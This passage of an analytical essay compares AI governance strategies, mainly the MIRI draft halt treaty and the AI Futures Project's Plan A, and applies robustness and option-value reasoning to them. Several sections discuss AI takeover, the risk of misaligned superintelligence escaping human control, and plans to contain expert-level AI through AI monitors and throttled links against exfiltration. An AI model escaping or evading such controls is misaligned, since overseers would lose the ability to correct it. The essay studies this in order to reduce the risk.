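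This dispute is partly about how to define "pivotal act". If somebody found a cheap alignment method and every developer adopted it, the danger could end without any dramatic event, and the revised definition would probably still count the discovery as a pivotal act. But people also disagree about whether alignment will ever be that cheap, and whether the world's well-behaved AI systems could contain a dangerous one built by a single secret project. Someone optimistic about both has little reason to want a pivotal act.

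### International monopolies

Governments could instead try to stop rival projects by agreement. Under an international monopoly, only one jointly governed body would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed such a body in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on all other advanced AI development, including by their own companies, and would share the benefits. Other developers could still build narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks. The proposal sets aside whether states would agree to it.

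Scher and colleagues object to joint development now because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and putting an international body in charge would not change that. They might accept something similar later, since their possible conditions for lifting a halt include creating a globally monitored AI project. Kokotajlo objects for a different reason: he thinks whoever ran a single project would have too much power over everyone else. He wants several companies in several countries to have AI of similar quality.

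A monopoly of this kind is as large as a halt. How reversible it is depends on what the consortium has built. Members could dissolve the consortium in its early years, but that would not remove a superintelligence it had already created.

### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which includes Scher, published its draft treaty in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the initial members of its Executive Council. They would try to recruit as many other countries as possible, because halting alone would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies would catch up about six months after a pause by the United States alone. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

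The treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times the upper limit, respectively. People could still use existing models, and the treaty exempts safe specialised applications such as self-driving cars.

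It also bans some research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without any monitoring. Limits on computation alone would therefore stop working soon. A single breakthrough could also shorten that time by years without warning. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

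To verify all this, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would find existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (standard AI chips that cost about $30,000 each in 2025) would have to keep their hardware in a monitored facility. Research is harder to inspect than hardware, but probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. If a country or group still tried to build superintelligence, coalition members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project.

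Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as support grows. But they do not think governments can safely wait until the danger is obvious. Once somebody has trained an AI that can cause a catastrophe simply by running, inspectors must control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which is much more intrusive.

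The authors also admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, hurting the industry and financial markets, and ending the American lead. They acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets and that governments could abuse their new powers to track chips and researchers, although they think that continuing to race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. The treaty might also fail to stop a covert project, and leaders could then have to choose between tolerating that risk and abandoning the halt and building superintelligence themselves.

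The draft is unusually open about its assumptions:

- Developers are not on track to solve alignment before somebody builds superintelligence.
- A 10 per cent chance of human extinction is enough to justify measures this costly.
- Building the most capable AI will continue to require thousands of specialised chips, at least for a while.
- The United States and China could persuade nearly every other country to join, and stop the rest.
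- Leaders would act if they understood the danger.
- Neither defensive technology nor AI systems that do alignment research are reliable enough to make a halt unnecessary.

### Plan A and Plan S

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, which sets out Plan A, also starts from the fear that developers will lose control of AI, but the plan does not stop progress. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through joint chip controls, a rising capability limit and a pause in the mid-2030s.

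Kokotajlo bases the plan on four principles. First, governments would buy time by banning explosive progress in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Second, they would make companies publish how they train their models, but not their conversations with customers, so that safety researchers could learn from one another and nobody could secretly give an AI a political agenda. Third, they would let other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. Fourth, they would make progress reversible. If the deal collapsed, they would destroy the computing capacity built since it began, so that the race would not resume at a much higher speed. Each side might hold a remote "kill switch" for the other's new data centres, or build its own in countries where its rival could easily destroy them. Kokotajlo suggests Mongolia for American data centres and Canada for Chinese ones.

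The team calls the obvious alternative Plan S, for "shut it all down". The MIRI treaty is a detailed version of it. Astral Codex Ten gives four reasons not to go that slowly.

One risk is that treaties collapse. Russia and the United States kept nuclear arms control going for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Even a fairly stable treaty is unlikely to survive if it has to last long enough. If a treaty had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, a figure invented for illustration, it would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 21 per cent chance of lasting thirty.

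A government might also hide some chips and gradually build a dangerous AI of its own. Under Plan A, the open projects can move fast enough to stay ahead of it, whereas under Plan S they stand still. This advantage is smaller than it looks because, as Kokotajlo acknowledges, a covert project would probably copy much of its progress from the open ones.

The third concern is that technology will keep improving outside the agreement. Better chips and algorithms might eventually let a university train a model that now requires a vast data centre, and a government could then hide a dangerous project almost anywhere. The MIRI treaty tries to prevent this by banning research. Astral Codex Ten expects stopping such progress entirely could require authoritarian-seeming measures, and prefers to finish the job first.

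The fourth reason is that AI might protect humanity from other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The longer governments delay AI, the greater the total risk from these dangers. Astral Codex Ten concludes that a delay of decades could be reasonable, but not one of centuries.

Plan A has its own problem with reversibility. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI progress, calls the extra computing capacity "dry tinder" because, if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the new data centres, the race would be faster than if there had never been a deal. Davidson would restrict data centres and let algorithms improve instead. Kokotajlo considers that a reasonable variant. He still prefers to let computing capacity grow, because governments can destroy chips but can't make researchers forget a discovery, and because safer ways of building AI might need ten times as much computation.

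The plan makes strong political assumptions. It stipulates that American leaders are wise and make only good choices, although it tries to have everyone else behave realistically. It also assumes that almost no chips escape inspection. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China could covertly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent confidence range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that both governments are competent and that China starts a year before the deal.

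The technical assumptions are at least as demanding. Developers must be able to keep expert-level AI under control even if it is not fully aligned. They would run it in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and use AI systems from other companies and countries to monitor it. The expert-level AI must then help solve alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve it alone in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could do so in a few years.

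Kokotajlo does not think success is likely. According to 80,000 Hours, the authors give governments a 5 to 20 per cent chance of adopting something like Plan A. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), a company's guide to the scenario, puts their estimate at 3 to 15 per cent. Even if governments adopt Plan A, Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which would make the start of Plan A more gradual than in the original story.

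### How the two plans score

The scores below are judgements based on what each plan would require.

| Property | MIRI draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Very high. It stops frontier training everywhere and bans some research. | Very high. It puts nearly all AI chips under inspection and transforms the economy. |
| Irreversibility | Fairly low. Governments can lift the limits but can't recover lost time. | Low for new data centres, high for published research, and very high once AI has the final say over nuclear launch. |
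| Concentration | High. Its authors call preventing superintelligence until the risks are under control the only acceptable solution. | High for a government that adopts it. Its authors are less committed and invite rival plans. |
| Dependence on one world model | High. Chips must be traceable, and the treaty may have to last for decades. | High. Chips must be traceable, and people must be able to control expert-level AI. |

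The plans are similar in size, so size can't explain why someone would prefer one to the other. They differ more clearly in how reversible they are. The MIRI treaty keeps the option of building superintelligence later, while Plan A is meant to end with AI systems holding powers that people may never be able to take back. Proponents of Plan A would reply that a halt's reversibility is also a weakness, because the halt can collapse and leave the world where it started.

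The two world models overlap a great deal. Both plans fail if a small, hidden cluster of chips is enough to build superintelligence, or if the United States and China will not cooperate. Scher and colleagues disagree with Kokotajlo mainly about whether people can keep a treaty or a large population of expert-level AI systems under control for longer. Scher and colleagues think it unlikely that early human-level AI will be aligned, or safe to use if it is not, and call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. Kokotajlo thinks that people can probably control AI at that level and that a complete halt probably would not last. He says he might switch to something like Plan S if it proved more feasible and more stable.

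## The charge that robust strategies become cautious

Both the MIRI treaty and Plan A could do serious harm if their authors turned out to be wrong about AI. Critics of robust planning think this is enough to keep such plans off any list of robust measures. Their argument has three premises:

1. Planners who look for robust measures reject anything that has a grave downside in at least one scenario.
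2. Every decisive measure, such as a halt or an international monopoly, has a grave downside in at least one scenario.
3. In some plausible scenarios, only a decisive measure can prevent catastrophe.

If all three premises are true, robust planners discard measures that the world may need. But it is odd to hold all three at once. If only a halt prevents catastrophe in some scenario, every moderate strategy ends in catastrophe there. A planner who consistently rejected everything with a grave downside would therefore reject the moderate strategies too, along with doing nothing, and would have no options left. The planner gets a cautious list only by counting the harm that a measure causes and overlooking the harm that it fails to prevent.

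*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, argues that the default course of AI development has a high likelihood of catastrophe, including human extinction. The costs of a halt will look much smaller to anyone who accepts this and compares a halt with a dangerous default than to someone who compares it with a stable present. Regret counts both the costs of a halt and the harm from continuing without one. In the invented table of strategies, for example, the moderate mix had its largest regret in the scenario where the halt did best.

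### Whether decisive measures are harmful, and whether anyone needs them

The claim that decisive measures carry grave risks has good support. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner considers the argument that only strict nonproliferation can stop people from using advanced AI to kill thousands or millions. She accepts most of the steps but rejects the conclusion, because she thinks a government that seriously tried to keep such models out of most hands would fail and damage freedom in the process.

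Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* adds that restricting AI to a few developers creates new dangers. If many applications depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. Only researchers at those few developers would have the deep access that safety research needs. As training became cheaper, governments would need increasingly draconian measures to maintain the restrictions.

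These objections are weaker against a power that a government holds only in reserve. Officials might still abuse it or act on a false alarm, but whether that is a grave downside depends on how the law limits them.

Whether safety ever requires a decisive measure is more contentious. The critics need only one plausible scenario in which it does, and *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* points to one in which alignment is very hard.

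Narayanan and Kapoor would give that scenario little weight. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to putting such risks aside and rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can manage the danger by controlling AI systems without aligning them. A planner under deep uncertainty can't assume that either side is right, so the analysis must still include the scenario in which alignment is very hard.

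Moderate measures might make decisive ones less necessary, though. A later Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns that if governments don't invest in resilience now, they may have to take extraordinary action in the future, which would be more onerous and less effective. This is plausible for cyberattacks and engineered diseases, since people can patch software and stockpile respirators. It is much less plausible for an uncontrollable superintelligence, the main danger that supporters of a halt have in mind.

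The critics therefore argue reasonably that decisive measures are dangerous in some scenarios and necessary in others. Their weakest claim is about what planners reject, which readers can check against the lists of measures that several groups have published.

### How two groups chose their measures

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, by Janků, Bogerd and colleagues, recommends twenty policies for Europe. The Centre, a European think tank, started with more than forty and looked for those that would do well in five futures:

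- Plateau, in which AI progress slows.
- Big AI, in which a few companies dominate.
- Arms Race, in which the United States and China compete for strategic advantage.
- Diplomacy, in which an accident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to cooperate.
- Takeoff, in which AI systems fully automate AI research.

Seven of the Centre's staff independently assessed every policy. They scored each one from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability and difficulty of implementation, and judged how it would perform in each scenario. They also said how confident they were in recommending it and chose their ten favourites. The Centre kept twenty policies that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those with both high confidence and many top-ten votes.

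The Centre flagged a policy as potentially controversial if three or more of the seven saw significant downsides in particular scenarios, or thought that the policy's value depended heavily on which future arrived. It says explicitly that a flag does not mean rejection, so the Centre did not adopt the rule that the critics attribute to robust planners.

The Centre's twenty policies look much as if they were chosen to avoid doing harm in any of its five futures. The Centre describes how each policy would perform in each future, and it never names a future in which a policy would do harm, only ones in which it would be less urgent or less relevant. It also says that it gave priority to "robust, tractable interventions" over those that suit only particular scenarios or face political difficulty, and it acknowledges that important measures may be missing as a result. Its methodology does not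 list the rejected policies, so an outsider can't tell whether the evaluators rejected a halt or never considered one.

One of the surviving strategies, the Centre's proposed "CERN for AI", is hard to call timid. Named after the European particle physics laboratory, it would be jointly governed by several countries and have enough computing power for frontier research. It would look for more trustworthy ways of building general-purpose AI, develop safety methods for others to use and apply AI to problems such as pandemics. The Centre says that "scale is non-negotiable" because smaller, scattered efforts have repeatedly had little effect, and it rates the project in its highest category of difficulty.

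But this institution would not have an international monopoly on building advanced AI, and American and Chinese companies could carry on as before. The evaluators were evidently willing to recommend something large and difficult, but they did not recommend stopping other developers.

Part of the explanation may lie in how the Centre for Future Generations set up the problem. It built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations, then discarded the ones that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. One question is whether at least twenty countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, will make a binding agreement that either allows only designated international companies to develop the most powerful AI or bans its development altogether. A monopoly and a halt therefore appear as events that Europe may have to live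 with. That makes sense for a region that can't impose either, but Europe could campaign for one, and a planner could test that campaign as a policy.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, used a different procedure. Its list is a response to AI company employees who had called on governments to "pace" frontier AI development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues say that AI may soon automate AI research completely, but that nobody knows how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. They are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm. They therefore required every recommendation to meet five criteria. They explicitly oppose broad bans on data centres; the other exclusions below are inferences from the criteria.

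| What a recommendation must do | What this rules out |
|---|---|
| Target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm | A ban on new data centres or on AI development in general |
| Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up | Withdrawing current models or switching off the chips that run them |
| Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely | An immediate halt |
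| Avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries | A pause by one country alone |
| Avoid creating a regulator that people are likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies | A licensing system that leaves only a few developers |

Fist and colleagues do prepare for stronger measures. They want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models, to set thresholds for unacceptable risk when AI systems do AI research. CAISI would also plan how companies could move researchers and computing power from the riskiest work to safety research, defence and wider use of existing AI. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, the government would consider carrying out the plan, but Fist and colleagues stress that they are not asking anyone to commit to doing so. Winter and Bullock similarly want governments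 to acquire the ability to act before they decide whether to use it.

### Two searches for agreement

Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked which policy objectives people with different plans could support. They rated nine strategic visions for feasibility and for how well each deals with AI takeover, war and the concentration of power. The visions differ in how far governments control AI and how centralised its development is, as BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory* explains. Better cybersecurity at AI developers suited almost all the visions, while a larger American lead over China suited some but not others.

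This test differs from the Centre's because a vision is a view about what to do, not a possible future. If an objective suits eight of the nine visions, people with very different plans can work on it together. But it might not do much good in eight out of nine possible futures, since some of the visions may be badly mistaken about the world.

The search for agreement is even clearer in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025. Three of its authors, including Kokotajlo, had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and quickly become superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much slower change. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought the two groups together after a workshop where participants tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the next few years.

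Their eleven points of agreement include six about policy:

- Alignment is unsolved, so governments and companies should fund research on it and also develop controls that work without it.
- Nobody should give today's AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Developers should be open about their safety measures, and independent auditors should check them.
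- Governments need enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- Governments should watch for rapid improvement in AI capabilities that a company keeps secret.

The joint statement says that many such actions are sensible in any possible future. That may well be true, but the two sides do not agree that these actions would be sufficient. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say in the same document that they expect controls to fail as AI becomes more superhuman, unless somebody has solved alignment. Eight months later they released Plan A, which includes chip controls, a capability ceiling and a pause, and the joint statement has nothing like these.

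Narayanan and Kapoor left out some of their preferred policies too. They want governments to encourage competition, including through open models that anyone can download, even though they accept that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. To find agreement, both sides left out their most distinctive proposals, including one that would make powerful AI more widely available.

### What the lists contain

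The table below sorts examples from the three longer lists by what they would provide. Some would fit in more than one row.

| Kind of measure | Centre for Future Generations | Fist and colleagues | Asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Tools for checking how other countries develop and use AI | Public reporting on the automation of AI research; intelligence on foreign projects | Audits, safety reports and protection for whistleblowers |
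| Capacity | More AI experts in government; a unified capital market; more data centres | At least $84 million a year for CAISI; more electricity and data centres | Technical expertise in government |
| Security | AI-powered cyber defence; high-security data centres | Protection against theft of AI models; defences against cyberattacks and pandemics | Controls on AI systems that may be misaligned |
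| Research | Safety science; the CERN for AI | Prizes and government programmes for verification technology | Alignment and interpretability |
| Binding limits | No cap on AI development | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment; compulsory screening of DNA orders | No autonomous control of critical systems by current AI |

None of the lists would cap the capability of the most advanced AI, pause its development or give one international body the sole right to build it. The Centre even suggests that the EU consider raising the training compute threshold for its safety rules on the most powerful models, currently 10²⁵ FLOP. The MIRI treaty would ban new training runs at a tenth of the current threshold.

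The critics are therefore right that these planners stop short of the decisive measures. But much of what the planners recommend would make such measures easier to adopt later. Six of the Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations concern verification technology, which rival countries would need to check each other's compliance with a treaty. The Institute says that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on it. The Centre wants Europe to develop similar technology and host inspections for rivals that don't trust each other. This work would help a government that later wanted a halt, although nothing on either list obliges a government to use it.

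Some items on the lists are also controversial. Seven of the Institute for Progress's recommendations aim to extend the American lead over China from about eight months to possibly more than two years. They include tighter controls on the machines that China needs to make advanced chips. Extending the lead is the objective that divided the nine strategic visions, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat export controls as a form of nonproliferation, which they reject. One group of planners can evidently consider a measure low-regret while another thinks it does harm.

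Both think tanks also want more data centres. Someone who expects alignment to be very hard could see this as a grave downside, because extra computing power would speed up an uncontrolled race. The Centre, by contrast, rates more computing infrastructure as critical in its Takeoff scenario. A planner who rejected everything that looked dangerous from any serious point of view would have had to drop these recommendations. The planners' exclusions therefore depended partly on which dangers they already took seriously.

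### The measure, the search for consensus and the politics

Defenders of robust planning can reply that critics confuse three causes of caution. Planners might reject a decisive measure because it scores badly for robustness, because the evaluators can't agree on it, or because it looks politically impossible. On this view, only the first reason counts against robust planning.

The Institute for Progress's list is the best evidence that the way regret is measured can itself make a strategy cautious. The Institute considers how much would be lost by adopting a policy if automated AI research proved harmless, and an immediate halt fails that test however great its benefits might be in other scenarios. It has no matching test for how much the world would lose if the research proved catastrophic and governments had taken only precautions with little downside. The idea of a low-regret policy has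 the same gap, since a policy can do little harm if the danger never arrives and still be useless if it does. A full calculation of regret would count both errors, so the caution comes from a one-sided measure that robust planners don't have to use.

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the rule in the critics' first premise. They want policies that remain helpful, "or at least not harmful", if their key assumptions turn out to be wrong. Yet they don't apply the rule consistently. They recommend that governments cautiously promote open models and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect, although nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. They don't give nonproliferation the same leeway. They also have other reasons for rejecting it: they think governments couldn't enforce it and that it would probably increase the risks it is supposed to reduce.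 But a planner who believes that superintelligence is near could use the same rule to exclude open models and recommend that governments cautiously begin restricting AI.

In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish robustness from agreement. They say that policymakers should prefer policies that are acceptable to people with a wide range of values, which they call value pluralism, and should also prefer policies that still work if their assumptions are wrong. A policy can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a government creates a legal power to stop training runs, for use only if AI systems become able to escape human control. An expert who thinks this will never happen has little reason to put the power on a joint list of policies. The same expert might still admit that it would do little harm if AI remained controllable and a great deal of good if it didn't. The power would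 then be robust by that expert's own estimates, even though it was left off the list.

The distinction is not sharp. If people disagree about policy because they have different world models, a policy they all support has passed a kind of robustness test. But Robust Decision Making doesn't require people to agree on a recommendation. Agreement is also weaker evidence of robustness when people start with similar views, as seven colleagues at one think tank may well do.

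Political tractability matters to performance too, since a policy that no government will adopt does no good in any scenario. But the Centre's evaluators scored tractability only once, based on current institutions and political appetite, even though they judged each policy's performance in five futures. In the Diplomacy future, a serious AI incident leads governments to negotiate safety standards and possibly a pause, so a halt that looks hopeless today could be feasible there. Astral Codex Ten defends Plan A on these grounds, citing Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises and that the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready.

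*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor answer questions about their essay, is less hopeful. They expect even the "easy" policies that both sides support to be a huge challenge, and say that if governments can't manage those, there is little hope for radical ones. This is a sensible reason to begin with the easy policies, but a weaker reason to leave out the radical ones, because what governments find difficult in ordinary times is a poor guide to what they will do in an emergency. Frightened governments could plausibly agree to stop a few dozen training runs sooner than EU countries would harmonise their insolvency laws, which one of the Centre's recommendations would require.

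The Centre did not apply its political filter strictly. Three of the nineteen policies it rates for tractability have the lowest rating: the unified capital market, national tax reform to prepare for job losses, and reducing Europe's dependence on foreign energy, materials and military protection. All three are ambitious, but none would restrict AI. Low tractability alone therefore can't explain why restrictions are missing.

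The defenders' reply is convincing for the joint statement and the nine visions, since both exercises looked for agreement and neither tested a halt across scenarios. It is less convincing for the Institute for Progress, whose cost criterion would exclude an immediate halt even if everyone supported it and governments were ready to adopt it. All three causes affected the Centre's exercise, and its published results don't show which mattered most.

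Planners could test whether the robustness criterion itself rules out decisive measures by changing the order of the steps. They would first score a halt, an international monopoly, a package of moderate measures and doing nothing in every scenario, including one in which alignment is very hard. They would publish those scores before considering politics or whether the evaluators agreed on a recommendation. If the decisive measures dropped out at that stage, under several reasonable measures of robustness, the critics would have a strong case against the method. If they dropped out only after the planners applied the other filters, the planners could address the problem by keeping those filters separate and showing readers what each one removed.

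## Can robustness analysis recommend an irreversible move?

Anyone who scores decisive measures in every scenario also has to consider timing. The invented table of strategies assumed that planners choose once, using what they know today. In practice they can often wait and learn more before choosing, which counts against any irreversible step.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wilderness that people could develop now or preserve for the time being. If they may later learn how much the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an extra benefit, because they can still decide whether to develop it after they learn more. The economist Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Both arguments apply even to someone who cares only about average results.

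According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, acting now sacrifices the value of waiting to learn only when the step is irreversible, its outcome is uncertain, and more can be learned before acting.

Suppose, in an invented example, that the world is in one of two equally likely states. A decisive move yields 80 points in the favourable state and 10 in the unfavourable one. Holding back yields 40 in both. Planners who have to choose today, once and for all, should act:

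- Act now: ½ × 80 + ½ × 10 = 45
- Never act: 40

But if they can wait, find out which state they are in and then choose, they will act in the favourable state and hold back in the other:

- Wait, learn, then choose: ½ × 80 + ½ × 40 = 60

Acting now beats never acting by 5 points, and it also gives up 15 points that the planners could have gained by waiting.

How much planners gain by waiting depends on how much they learn. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that option value can't exceed the value of the information. If waiting produces only a forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 53 instead of 60. A forecast that is right less than about 57 per cent of the time is worthless here, because planners who followed it would do worse than if they had acted at once. Waiting five years for alignment research therefore has little option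 value if experts are likely to be just as divided at the end.

Waiting may also reduce the payoff. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait from the net value of waiting, though both are called option value. If delay lowers the payoff by 5 points in both states, the learning is still worth 15 points, but the net value of waiting is only 10. Planners should base their decision on the net value.

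### When waiting is irreversible too

In the wilderness example, waiting seems safe because the land will still be there next year. With pollution, a government can keep its options open by acting early. It can relax its restrictions if it later finds that people care little about a lake, but if it waits and the lake's ecosystem collapses, new rules won't bring the ecosystem back. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, for instance when someone buys equipment that has only one use. Planners may therefore lose something permanently whether they act or wait.

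In the example, let m be the probability that the chance to act disappears while the planners wait. If missing the chance leaves them with 40 points, waiting is worth

60(1 − m) + 40m = 60 − 20m,

and acting now is better only when m exceeds 75 per cent. If missing the chance leaves them with 10 points, waiting is worth 60 − 50m, and acting now is better once m exceeds 30 per cent.

Suppose the chance to act has a 10 per cent risk of disappearing each year. Planners who would be left with 40 points if it disappeared could wait up to 13 years for the answer, while those who would be left with 10 could wait only three. If they will get only the forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, the two cut-offs fall from 75 and 30 per cent to about 62 and 19 per cent.

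A move that planners can undo is much easier to justify. Suppose reversing a mistaken move leaves them with 30 points, 10 fewer than if they had held back. Acting now is then worth ½ × 80 + ½ × 30 = 55 points. If a missed chance leaves 40 points, acting now beats waiting once m exceeds 25 per cent. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if a missed chance leaves 10 points.

### The same choice without probabilities

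All these figures rely on odds that the parties to a dispute about AI would not accept. A robustness analysis can avoid odds by using four scenarios, one for each combination of a favourable or unfavourable state and a chance to act that lasts or disappears. The table applies the earlier measures to these scenarios.

| Measure | Act now, irreversibly | Act now, with the option to undo | Wait (missed chance leaves 40) | Wait (missed chance leaves 10) |
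|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result | 10 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Largest regret | 30 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| Scenarios at 30 or more | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Scenarios at 60 or more | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

A robustness analysis can recommend an irreversible move. If the only alternative is to wait, minimax regret and satisficing with a threshold of 60 favour acting irreversibly in both versions of the example. Maximin favours waiting when a missed chance leaves 40 points and ranks the two options equally when it leaves 10.

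The recommendation is fragile, though. Minimax regret would give the same answer if the chance to act had only a 1 per cent probability of disappearing, even though waiting would then be worth at least 59.5 points and acting irreversibly only 45. Planners who use this rule have to decide whether the scenarios in which the chance disappears are plausible enough to include, and that decision will revive most of the disagreement about probabilities. The reversible move is a safer recommendation because it does at least as well as the irreversible one on every measure in the table.

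### Climate policy

Researchers have used robustness methods to argue for a very large, early commitment on climate change. In a 2019 study in *Nature Climate Change*, Jonathan Lamontagne and colleagues examined which strategies for cutting emissions lead to a "tolerable" future. They adapted a widely used model of the economy and climate and ran it through 5.2 million scenarios. According to Truthdig's *New Study Calls for ‘Immediate Action’ on Climate Crisis*, the scenarios combined 24 uncertainties, such as population growth and how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

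Tutella (2019), in *Study finds global action needed to ensure acceptable climate futures*, reports that a future had to pass three tests to count as tolerable. Warming at the end of the century had to be no more than 2°C, the cost of cutting emissions had to be below 3 per cent of the world's economic output, and the damage from climate change had to be below 2 per cent. Without the cost test, the most drastic cuts would have looked best almost automatically.

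Few scenarios passed. Tufts University's *Few pathways to an acceptable climate future without immediate action* (2019) describes one route, making energy production carbon-neutral by 2030 and hoping that the climate is fairly insensitive to carbon dioxide. If it is more sensitive, there is less time to act, and in some scenarios it may already be too late. Future Hindsight's *Achieving Tolerable Climate*, a summary of a podcast interview with Lamontagne, says that even a 50 per cent chance of a tolerable future requires net zero emissions by 2030.

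Rapid cuts were therefore robust only in a weak sense. Lamontagne and colleagues found that rapid cuts often failed, but that failure was nearly certain without them across a very wide range of climate sensitivities. The results were similar under many other definitions of "tolerable", which is evidence that the researchers had not picked thresholds to suit their conclusion.

The study is a limited guide to drastic action in general. Where it is already too late to meet the target, every strategy fails, and counting passes doesn't distinguish a strategy that holds warming to 2.5°C from one that allows 4°C. The results also come from a single adapted model. Finally, the study supports urgent action more clearly than irreversible action, because governments can slow or stop emissions cuts later, even though they can't recover money already spent on wind farms.

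Several of the same researchers later asked whether governments should fix their emission cuts in advance or adjust them as they learn. In *Adaptive mitigation strategies hedge against extreme climate futures*, Marangoni, Lamontagne and colleagues (2021) compared fixed schedules with rules that set the cuts every five years based on the global temperature and how fast it was rising. They assumed that the share of emissions cut could rise by at most four percentage points a year, so the world could not reach carbon neutrality before about 2040.

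The adaptive rules usually did better. For the same expected spending, an adaptive rule halved the chance of more than 4°C of warming. For the same expected warming, it could lower the peak cost by 0.1 to 0.7 per cent of GDP. When the team tested the strategies on a more sensitive climate and higher damages, adapting avoided losses worth as much as 10 per cent of today's consumption.

Adapting to new temperature readings made almost no difference for the most extreme strategies. A planner who wants to minimise warming above 2°C should cut emissions as fast as possible whatever the readings are. A planner who maximises the model's standard measure of economic welfare should respond to the readings, and would accept median peak warming of 3.8°C, compared with 2.4°C under the fastest cuts. The value of keeping a choice open therefore depends on the planner's goal as well as on what will be learned.

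Marangoni and colleagues assume that governments can measure temperatures and emission cuts perfectly, and they leave out natural weather variation. They also warn that learning is slow. When they wrote, the UN's climate panel still gave the same range for climate sensitivity as scientists had 40 years earlier. AI planners are worse off, because no instrument measures how close a system is to escaping human control.

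### Nuclear power

Nuclear programmes are closer to irreversible, since a government can't get its money back from a reactor it no longer wants. The case for committing early is also less clear. *Probabilistic Identification of Technology Tipping Points in Deeply Decarbonised Energy Systems* (2026) models many possible energy futures for Great Britain and Germany. The British scenarios fall into two groups. In one, nuclear output grows to as much as about 400 terawatt-hours, and in the other Britain builds little or no new nuclear capacity. The outcome depends heavily on construction costs, financing conditions and competition from other technologies.

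A government can't decide whether to support a large programme from a split like this alone. It would need to know how much it would lose by building reactors in a future that suits other technologies, and how much it would lose by having none in a future that suits nuclear power. State support also changes the odds, because governments can make finance cheaper and so help create the conditions in which their bet succeeds, although they have much less control over construction costs.

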